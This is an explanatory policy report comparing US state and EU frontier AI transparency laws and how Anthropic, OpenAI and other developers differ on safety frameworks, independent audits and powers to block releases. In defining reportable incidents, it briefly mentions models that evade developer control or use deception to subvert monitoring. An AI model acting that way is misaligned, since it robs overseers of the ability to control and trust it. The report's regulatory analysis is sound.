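# How frontier AI developers differ on transparency duties, safety frameworks and independent audit in AI law

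## What frontier AI transparency laws require, and the terms of the dispute

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that train the most capable general AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the government. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union covers the same companies under its AI Act, which regulates AI more generally, and has a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply.

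The main parties to the dispute over these laws are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Microsoft; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. California's legislators found that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, though not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. Publication is therefore less disputed than what should follow it. The companies differ over whether outsiders should check that a developer kept to its framework, whether outsiders should judge the danger of a model for themselves, and whether any public body should be able to stop a release.

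### Who the state laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one that follows California's law closely, often word for word. Illinois came third with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives the signing date as July 6, 2026, while another law firm gives July 7.

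All three statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later work on the model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above the threshold in mid-2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

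Whoever trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large*, and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A young company with a very capable model but little revenue is therefore exempt from the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passes that threshold. California's legislators warned in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws). New York's Act applies to any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer based elsewhere can still be covered.

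The laws address only what they define as catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Bias, fraud on an ordinary scale, job losses, harm to children, and information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere all fall outside the definition.

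### What a covered developer must do

The central duty requires each large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website, and implement and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer then applies, and its review of those safeguards before release. Others include the use of third parties to assess risks, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and the dangers of using a model inside the company before releasing it.

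None of the three statutes sets the thresholds or safeguards. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York's wording, "describes in detail" and "handles", is somewhat more demanding. Each developer therefore writes its own rules and faces a civil penalty for breaking them. It must review its framework at least once a year and can change it, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

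When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card that developers usually issue with a model. Smaller developers need only give their website, a contact method, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use every three months, unless they set or agree to another schedule. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

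Incident reporting applies to every frontier developer, large or not. The states share a definition of a critical safety incident that is narrower than the name suggests. It covers:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
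- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only deception by the model is reportable before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the theft alone would not count as an incident.

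California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, which can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are confidential, and the public learns of them through yearly anonymized summaries, which start in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

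Whistleblower protection varies most. California's law protects people who tell regulators or their employer about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025). Illinois protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill also requires a large developer to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and pass the reports to its officers and directors each quarter. Crowell & Moring lists whistleblower protection among the duties in all three states, but New York's amended RAISE Act has no such section, and Davis Wright Tremaine's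 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York as lacking these provisions. Employees there have to rely on whatever protection other laws give them.

Only Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. California and New York require a developer only to describe how it uses third parties. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". As those two laws are worded, a developer that used no outside evaluator for a model could simply report that it used none.

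All three laws also allow for a federal standard. In California and New York, a developer may meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. In Illinois, a designated federal standard can replace the whole Act, but only if it also requires third-party audits.

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois delays its framework and audit requirements by another year. It does not delay its requirements for transparency reports and incident reports. In 2027, Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarize assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require them to have. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the framework.

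| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million revenue in the preceding year | Same | Same |
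| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Transparency report or system card | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| State body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
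| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, of compliance |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European rules are structured differently, pairing a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers whose models carry "systemic risk", with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Because those duties are broad, independent experts drew up a code that shows how to meet them, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs and adheres to the code gains legal certainty and a lighter administrative burden. A company that does not sign must still obey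 the Act and show compliance some other way.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns catastrophic risk, and it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Like the American laws, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) starts from a framework that the company writes, but it requires considerably more than a description. The provider must define tiers of risk, state and justify the criteria by which it will call a risk acceptable, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The framework must also explain whether input from outsiders, including governments, affects a decision to go ahead.

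Before placing a model on the European market, the provider identifies and analyses the systemic risks and decides for itself whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy of the provider's safety framework within five business days of its confirmation, and a report on each model before release. According to BCLP, the provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

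The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The American statutes have no equivalent requirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the two exceptions: the provider has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or it could not secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce. Where the duty does apply, evaluators must get extensive access, including to the model's internal activations, its written chains of reasoning, and versions with the fewest safety mitigations, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

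Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported at the end of July 2025. That chapter contains the provisions on outside evaluators. xAI objected to the rest of the Code, the chapters on transparency and copyright, as "overreach". Meta signed none of it, calling the Code too restrictive and saying that it set Europe "down the wrong path", as TechInformed reported.

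The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers.

### Publishing, compliance audit and risk evaluation

Politicians and companies use the word "oversight" for three different activities. The first is publication, in which a developer discloses what it has promised and what it says it has done. The second is a compliance audit, in which an outside party compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework and with the law. The third is an independent risk evaluation, in which evaluators judge how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of the developer's framework.

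Whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether that framework suits the risks are separate questions, but they are easily confused. Crowell & Moring describe the Illinois audit as "examining model risks and mitigations", whereas the statute provides for an "audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The periodic review in the European Code separates the two questions into *adherence* and *adequacy*. Providers carry out both parts of that review themselves, while the Code's outside evaluators test the model.

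An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a company's framework contains this clause:

> Before release, we will test the model on ten simulated company networks. If it breaks into more than three, we will not release it until added safeguards bring the number down to three or fewer.

The company tests the model, which breaks into two of the ten networks, and then releases the model. Under a publication rule, the public can read the clause and a summary of the result. Experts can object that a limit of three networks is generous or that ten networks are too few, but they have to trust the company's score.

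A compliance auditor can check the records behind a score. She asks for the test logs, confirms that the test took place before the release and that the count was two, and checks that the people who approved the release had the result in front of them. The records are in order, so the company passes. If the staff had skipped the test to meet a launch date, she would have caught it, even if the model was harmless.

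The risk evaluator starts from the model. He obtains a version with the refusals removed, gives it better tools, and allows it fifty attempts at each network instead of the company's one. The model breaks into seven networks. He may conclude that the company's test was too weak to show what a determined attacker could achieve, or that the limit of three never made sense. The auditor's finding still stands, because the company did what it had promised.

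Even with the evaluator's new result, the clause gives nobody grounds to hold the model back, because the company complied with it. The three state laws do not let officials hold the model back on the basis of that result either. Registration is the closest those laws come to requiring approval. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's performance. The European Commission has a stronger power because it can recall a model, but only after the model has reached the market.

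### Where the six developers start from

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which includes a compliance audit, and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, the company released a governance framework designed to fit the three states' requirements. Anthropic also approved of the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. But Anthropic also wants independent risk evaluation and a power to stop releases, while OpenAI's program covers compliance audits, federal testing and a single national standard.

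In the table, "nothing said" means that the company did not address the point in its decision on the EU Code or in any reported response to SB 315. It may well have done so elsewhere, as Google and Microsoft have on certification, process audits and licensing. The publication column records only voluntary choices, since SB 53 already binds every large developer whose models cross its threshold.

| Developer | Publication | Outside audit or evaluation | Power to stop a release |
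|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed the whole EU Code; approved of SB 315 | Approved of SB 315, with its compliance audit; also wants outside evaluation of risk | Wants an agency with this power |
| OpenAI | Signed the whole EU Code; endorsed SB 315 | Endorsed SB 315, with its compliance audit; accepted external evaluation under the Code | Nothing said |
| Google | Signed the whole EU Code | Accepted external evaluation under the Code; nothing said on the Illinois audit | Nothing said |
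| Microsoft | Signed the whole EU Code | Accepted external evaluation under the Code; nothing said on the Illinois audit | Nothing said |
| Meta | Declined the whole EU Code | Declined the Code's external evaluation with the rest; nothing said on the Illinois audit | Nothing said |
| xAI | Signed the Code's safety and security chapter only | Accepted external evaluation under the Code; nothing said on the Illinois audit | Nothing said |

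## Anthropic: outside evaluation of risk and an agency that can stop a release

In July 2025 Anthropic wanted the law to require little more than disclosure. Eleven months later it proposed that outside evaluators assess how dangerous the leading models are, and that a government agency be able to block or deter a release based on their findings.

### Why Anthropic stopped relying on transparency

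Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), would have required each large developer to publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and to certify its own compliance with the framework, without outside checks. Lying about compliance would have become illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would also have applied. Anthropic called these interim steps because agreed safety standards and evaluation methods might take "months to years" to develop. It argued that rigid government standards would do harm in the meantime, since evaluation methods go out of date within months.

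In an August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, Anthropic (2024) warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. So it wanted "harder incentives" as well, and suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. The 2025 proposal included none of these.

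In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's change of position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or act destructively on its own, but it could not see what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main risks. Amodei drew this lesson from Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company commits itself to a rigid list, he wrote, requirements that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, but a legislature can't easily rewrite a statute. Transparency was meant to produce the evidence for a better-aimed law later.

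For Amodei, Claude Mythos Preview supplied that evidence. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei takes this as proof that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He believes that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. The announcement concludes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

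Amodei compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. His model for regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. He wants frontier models to undergo technical testing and auditing, and he wants the government to block or reverse releases that fall short. He adds that AI may later resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need even stricter rules.

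Mythos Preview is strong evidence about cyberattacks but much weaker evidence about biological weapons or loss of control, where Amodei offers a forecast. It also doesn't resolve a problem Anthropic itself complained about in 2025, that evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic would avoid that problem by keeping specific tests and pass marks out of the law.

### What developers would have to do

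Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. The first half covers developers, and the second covers society's defenses against biological and cyber attacks, such as screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling respirators.

The rules would cover any developer that trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the European Union's, and the spending test would cover well-funded companies with little revenue, which the state laws miss. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models will take less and less compute to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

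The duties focus on four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Automated research and development is included because it could speed up or worsen the other three. Since the 2025 proposal, cyber operations have been added, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons have been removed.

Each developer would publish and follow a safety framework, name the executive accountable for it, and certify its compliance to the agency every year. A materially false certificate would bring civil penalties. Anthropic's proposal relies on this self-certification and does not require a compliance audit like the one in Illinois. A government that adopted the proposal would therefore have less assurance than Illinois that each company had followed its own rules, though it would learn more about how dangerous the models are.

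The main new document would be a risk report, due at least every six months. State laws require information about each model separately, but this report would cover all the models a developer offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The developer would describe what the models can do, which threats it is tracking and what it has done about them, and estimate the remaining risk in each of the four categories. Anthropic wants the public version to give readers enough information to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to that of someone who had seen all of the developer's information.

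Anthropic asks for less than the state laws do on system cards. A developer would need one only when it released a model for general access that was materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything it had released before, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A model offered only to selected organizations, as Mythos Preview was, would not need one, but the next risk report would have to cover it.

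Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect their whole development environment against outside attackers and their own staff, and run regular penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in.

### The evaluator's access and right to disagree

Every covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of such a law's enactment. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the work could have no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions about the models and their safeguards.

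The European Code of Practice is more specific than Anthropic's framework about evaluators' access to models. The framework mentions model versions with weakened safeguards only in discussing how evaluators must protect them from theft, and it does not entitle evaluators to receive them.

The evaluator would then publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. The review would cover whether the report gave enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous and its redactions appropriate, and any disagreement with its key claims, especially about the level of risk. Evaluators could not reveal trade secrets or national security information, but would otherwise generally be free to publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them during the review. This freedom matters because a developer that controls publication can suppress unwelcome findings.

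Anthropic recognizes that companies may choose the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers and found that Anthropic gives the most detail on keeping evaluators independent.

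### When an agency could act

Anthropic is firm that governments should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. On how they should do it, the framework offers "a range of options" and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter version. The main option is an agency that reads the published documents and looks for any of four violations:

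1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with the safeguards working.

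The agency could then seek fines for releasing models with inadequately mitigated risks. It could also seek a ban on releasing more covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could have the developer restrict access to a model already in use.

In the invented example of the ten simulated networks, a model with its refusals removed broke into seven in the outside evaluator's test, although the company's own test had stayed within its limit of three. Under Anthropic's framework, he could publish that result and dispute the company's risk report. But the agency could rely on the fourth violation only if he also concluded that the released model, with its refusals in place, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic does not define "significant", so much would depend on his judgement.

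Anthropic lists several safeguards against misuse of these powers. The agency might have to go to court for any remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders if a catastrophe was imminent. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions through expedited judicial review. It would also have what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", meaning it could act only on one of the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. If government scientists disagreed with an evaluator's finding that the risk was acceptable, they could only argue that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. This limit protects developers from political interference, but it also makes the choice of evaluator decisive.

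The FAA comparison suggests more control than the framework provides. An airline cannot put a new type of airliner into service until the FAA has certified the design. Anthropic's framework does not require a developer to wait for the evaluator before releasing a model. The evaluator reviews a report that comes out every six months, so a model could be on sale for much of that time before anyone outside publishes an opinion on it. The proposed ban applies to the developer's *further* models. A legislature that wanted a check before release would have to add a waiting period.

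Pielemeier and colleagues describe Anthropic as wanting a new agency with "explicit power" to test models and block their release. They drew on both the June framework and Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower development and for outside evaluators embedded in the companies. The framework alone is more tentative.

### Anthropic's record on bills

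**SB 1047 (California, 2024).** As first drafted, this bill would have let the state sue developers whose safety plans fell short of a legal standard, even if no one had been harmed, and would have created a new agency to write guidance. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It argued that the state and its agencies might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe, and that the agencies had no firsthand experience of building frontier models. It wanted companies to write their own plans and to face liability if a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had materially contributed to it. It also wanted to drop the new agency and to let the state step in before any harm only if a company failed to publish or implement its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of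 catastrophe.

After legislators removed the agency and made many of the other changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It still worried that mandatory audits might miss the core safety questions, and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill and convened experts to advise on a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

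Anthropic now proposes much of what it resisted in 2024: an agency, remedies before any harm occurs, and compulsory outside review. Its August 2024 letter to Newsom said that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. In 2026 Anthropic does not claim that best practices have reached that point, and it still calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI young. It instead bases its case for stricter rules on how large the danger has become.

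**SB 53 (California, 2025).** Anthropic (2025) endorsed this law on September 8, 2025, three days after legislators last amended it and three weeks before Newsom signed it. It argued that competing developers might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programs, and that a legal duty would put them on an equal footing. It also wanted the bill to require more detail about tests and safeguards and to let regulators update the rules. Amodei told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the precise tests in the previous year's bill would have been too rigid and soon out of date.

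**The RAISE Act (New York, 2025).** Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support when the governor signed the Act, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly warned that the bill could endanger smaller companies by imposing multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. The bill's author called parts of that criticism misleading. New York had removed an audit requirement from the bill during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so the law Anthropic supported did not require outside audits.

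**SB 315 (Illinois, 2026).** Anthropic testified for this bill, as did OpenAI. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026, Capitol News Illinois) reports that legislators amended it in May 2026 on recommendations and requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI and Senate Republicans. The amendments specified who may carry out an audit and what it should include, protected proprietary information, added requirements to the safety framework, introduced disclosure statements and fees, and made clear that the Act created no civil liability. They also moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert does not say which of the four asked for which change, so her report is good evidence that Anthropic negotiated over the text, but does not establish whether it asked for the delay or the stricter audit rules.

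Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the testing proposal and for a separate plan on job losses. He did not say how much, or whether the money would go to research, lobbying or election campaigns. The only figure related to either plan on Anthropic's *Policy* page is $350 million for policy trials and partnerships on the economic effects of AI.

### Would the rules entrench the largest companies?

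Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that it can afford to follow but its challengers cannot. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in the same month that it published the framework. The rules also resemble its existing practices. When it endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier developers were already doing.

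Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, made a version of this objection in Illinois. Schweikert quotes him as calling the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups with few lawyers or none. But the bill requires the audit only for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei made the same point about SB 53, praising it for distinguishing between large and small companies.

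Kudon had a better point about the future. He said that in a market growing this fast, $500 million "is actually not that much money". Anthropic would adjust its figure for inflation and have an agency review it yearly, which helps a little. But its spending test would also cover a startup that spends $1 billion a year on research before it has many customers, while the state laws' heavier duties would not. That is the sort of company that might overtake Anthropic. There is a good safety reason to cover it, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. Still, the cost of regular evaluations would burden the startup more than Anthropic, which gives no estimate of that cost.

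Anthropic's support for a power to block releases is harder to explain as self-interest. An agency that acts on evidence of catastrophic risk is likely to act on the most capable models first. Anthropic makes some of these, including Mythos, which it told the public was too powerful for general release.

### Is 15 days too slow?

Anthropic's framework gives developers as long to report an incident as California does, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states also have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, which the framework lacks. Anthropic explained its objection to a 72-hour limit in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, which originally had one. It said that, in its experience of releasing models, so short a deadline was more likely to distract the people dealing with an incident than to help.

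That is a fair point about a full account of what went wrong, but it applies less to a short first notice, which takes little time to write and lets the authorities warn others. Anthropic supported the New York and Illinois laws with their 72-hour limits, so it evidently does not think the shorter deadline is unworkable.

Anthropic's framework defines incidents more broadly. It would make any unauthorized removal of a model's weights reportable, even if no one had yet been harmed. A law could easily combine this definition with the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois. But a federal law that matched Anthropic's framework and displaced state reporting rules could lengthen the deadline in those states.

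### Are there enough evaluators?

Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It proposes creating demand for evaluators and increasing their supply at the same time. Developers would keep running their own tests and would at first need only one outside evaluator. Governments would publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and help fund new ones. A government body could eventually do the evaluations itself. That idea has some basis in current practice, since Anthropic already submits its models before release to CAISI, the federal testing center, and to the UK AI Security Institute.

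Trade groups cited the same shortage in objecting to the Illinois audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found their argument weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and because the audit only checks whether a company followed its own framework. Neither reason applies to Anthropic's proposal, which would give the industry six months to prepare instead of the almost 18 that Illinois gave. Anthropic's evaluators would also have to judge the danger itself, and the NYU center notes that experts generally agree that safety benchmarks remain contested.

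The shortage of evaluators could also lead to penalties, because a developer that could not find a qualified one in time would fail to complete a required evaluation. That is the first of the four violations and could lead to a ban on the developer's next release. Anthropic's framework has no exception like the European Code's for providers that cannot find an evaluator, so the agency would have to either delay models that have no evaluator or accept evaluators it would otherwise have rejected.

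## OpenAI: compliance audits, federal testing and one national standard

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law under which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Under Anthropic's proposal, by contrast, a shortage of qualified evaluators could delay a release.

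OpenAI's blueprint is dated June 2, 2026, eight days before Anthropic published its framework. The blueprint covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. OpenAI thinks recursive self-improvement may be the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade, but the states' definition of catastrophic risk does not include it.

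### What developers would have to do

OpenAI would make the requirements of the three state laws federal and add to them. Each company would test its models for the severe risks, apply safeguards, and explain why the remaining risk was "appropriately managed". It would publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and disclose how it tracks progress towards recursive self-improvement. It could redact trade secrets, proprietary information and anything whose disclosure would weaken security. The blueprint sets no compute or revenue threshold and no pass marks for tests.

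OpenAI proposes an annual compliance audit, in which a large developer would hire an independent third party to check whether it had implemented its own framework and to examine its internal controls and governance. This is close to the Illinois audit. OpenAI also wants common audit standards, so that one audit could serve several jurisdictions.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that the blueprint's audit would leave a gap (Khan, 2026). The developer writes its own transparency reports and decides what to redact, and nobody checks whether the reports are complete. Khan suggests that companies also file an unredacted version with a regulator, as signatories of the European Code already do with their frameworks.

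Under OpenAI's blueprint, companies would report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", including dangerous behavior by a model and unauthorized access to sensitive weights. The state laws count a theft of weights as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so companies would report thefts earlier under OpenAI's version. But the word "deployed" seems to exclude a model that does damage while the company is still testing it. The blueprint gives no reporting deadline and does not name the body that would receive the reports.

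**Whistleblower protection.** Employers could not retaliate against employees who raise credible concerns about severe risks, safety failures, incidents or legal violations with managers, regulators or other authorities. This would fill the gap in New York's law and protect more people than the Illinois law, which covers only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents.

**Penalties and liability.** Companies would face "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules, but the blueprint does not specify them. It also rejects "blanket safe harbors", which shield companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. A developer that had passed its audit and followed CAISI's advice could therefore still be sued over a catastrophe, though the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protections. Khan calls the provision "a stance rather than a standard" because it does not settle who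 could sue, how careful a developer must have been, or whether compliance would count in the developer's favor.

### Why CAISI could test but not block

CAISI already tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI proposes making this testing compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

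If, in the invented example of the ten simulated networks, CAISI's testers broke into seven, above the company's limit of three, and recommended stronger safeguards, the public would learn of the result. But the company could publish a reply saying that real networks are better defended, and release the model unchanged.

OpenAI gives two reasons for stopping there. It wants several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper", and it wants to protect what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of versions and learning from each. Sam Altman, its chief executive, took the same position in Washington that week, urging lawmakers to fund testing by the Commerce Department and reject any requirement for approval before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

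A White House executive order issued the same week put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Altman said that the order "gets the balance right", but OpenAI planned to press President Trump to give the job to CAISI, a civilian body. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, also preferred CAISI. He argued that testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, is less likely to turn into a licensing system that nobody voted for.

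Khan accepts that it is worth preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's product, but thinks the blueprint sacrifices safety to do this, because publishing a warning does not prevent a release and a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. The objection is strongest for the worst risks. Bad publicity and damages might well be enough to make a developer fix a model that made ordinary break-ins somewhat easier, but they would be of little use after the release of an engineered virus.

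The arrangement is also in tension with the principle in OpenAI's blueprint that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, because each lab would decide whether to release its own models. OpenAI could reply that democratic control means Congress making general rules with good information, not officials ruling on individual products. That view is coherent, but Congress rarely acts as fast as companies release models.

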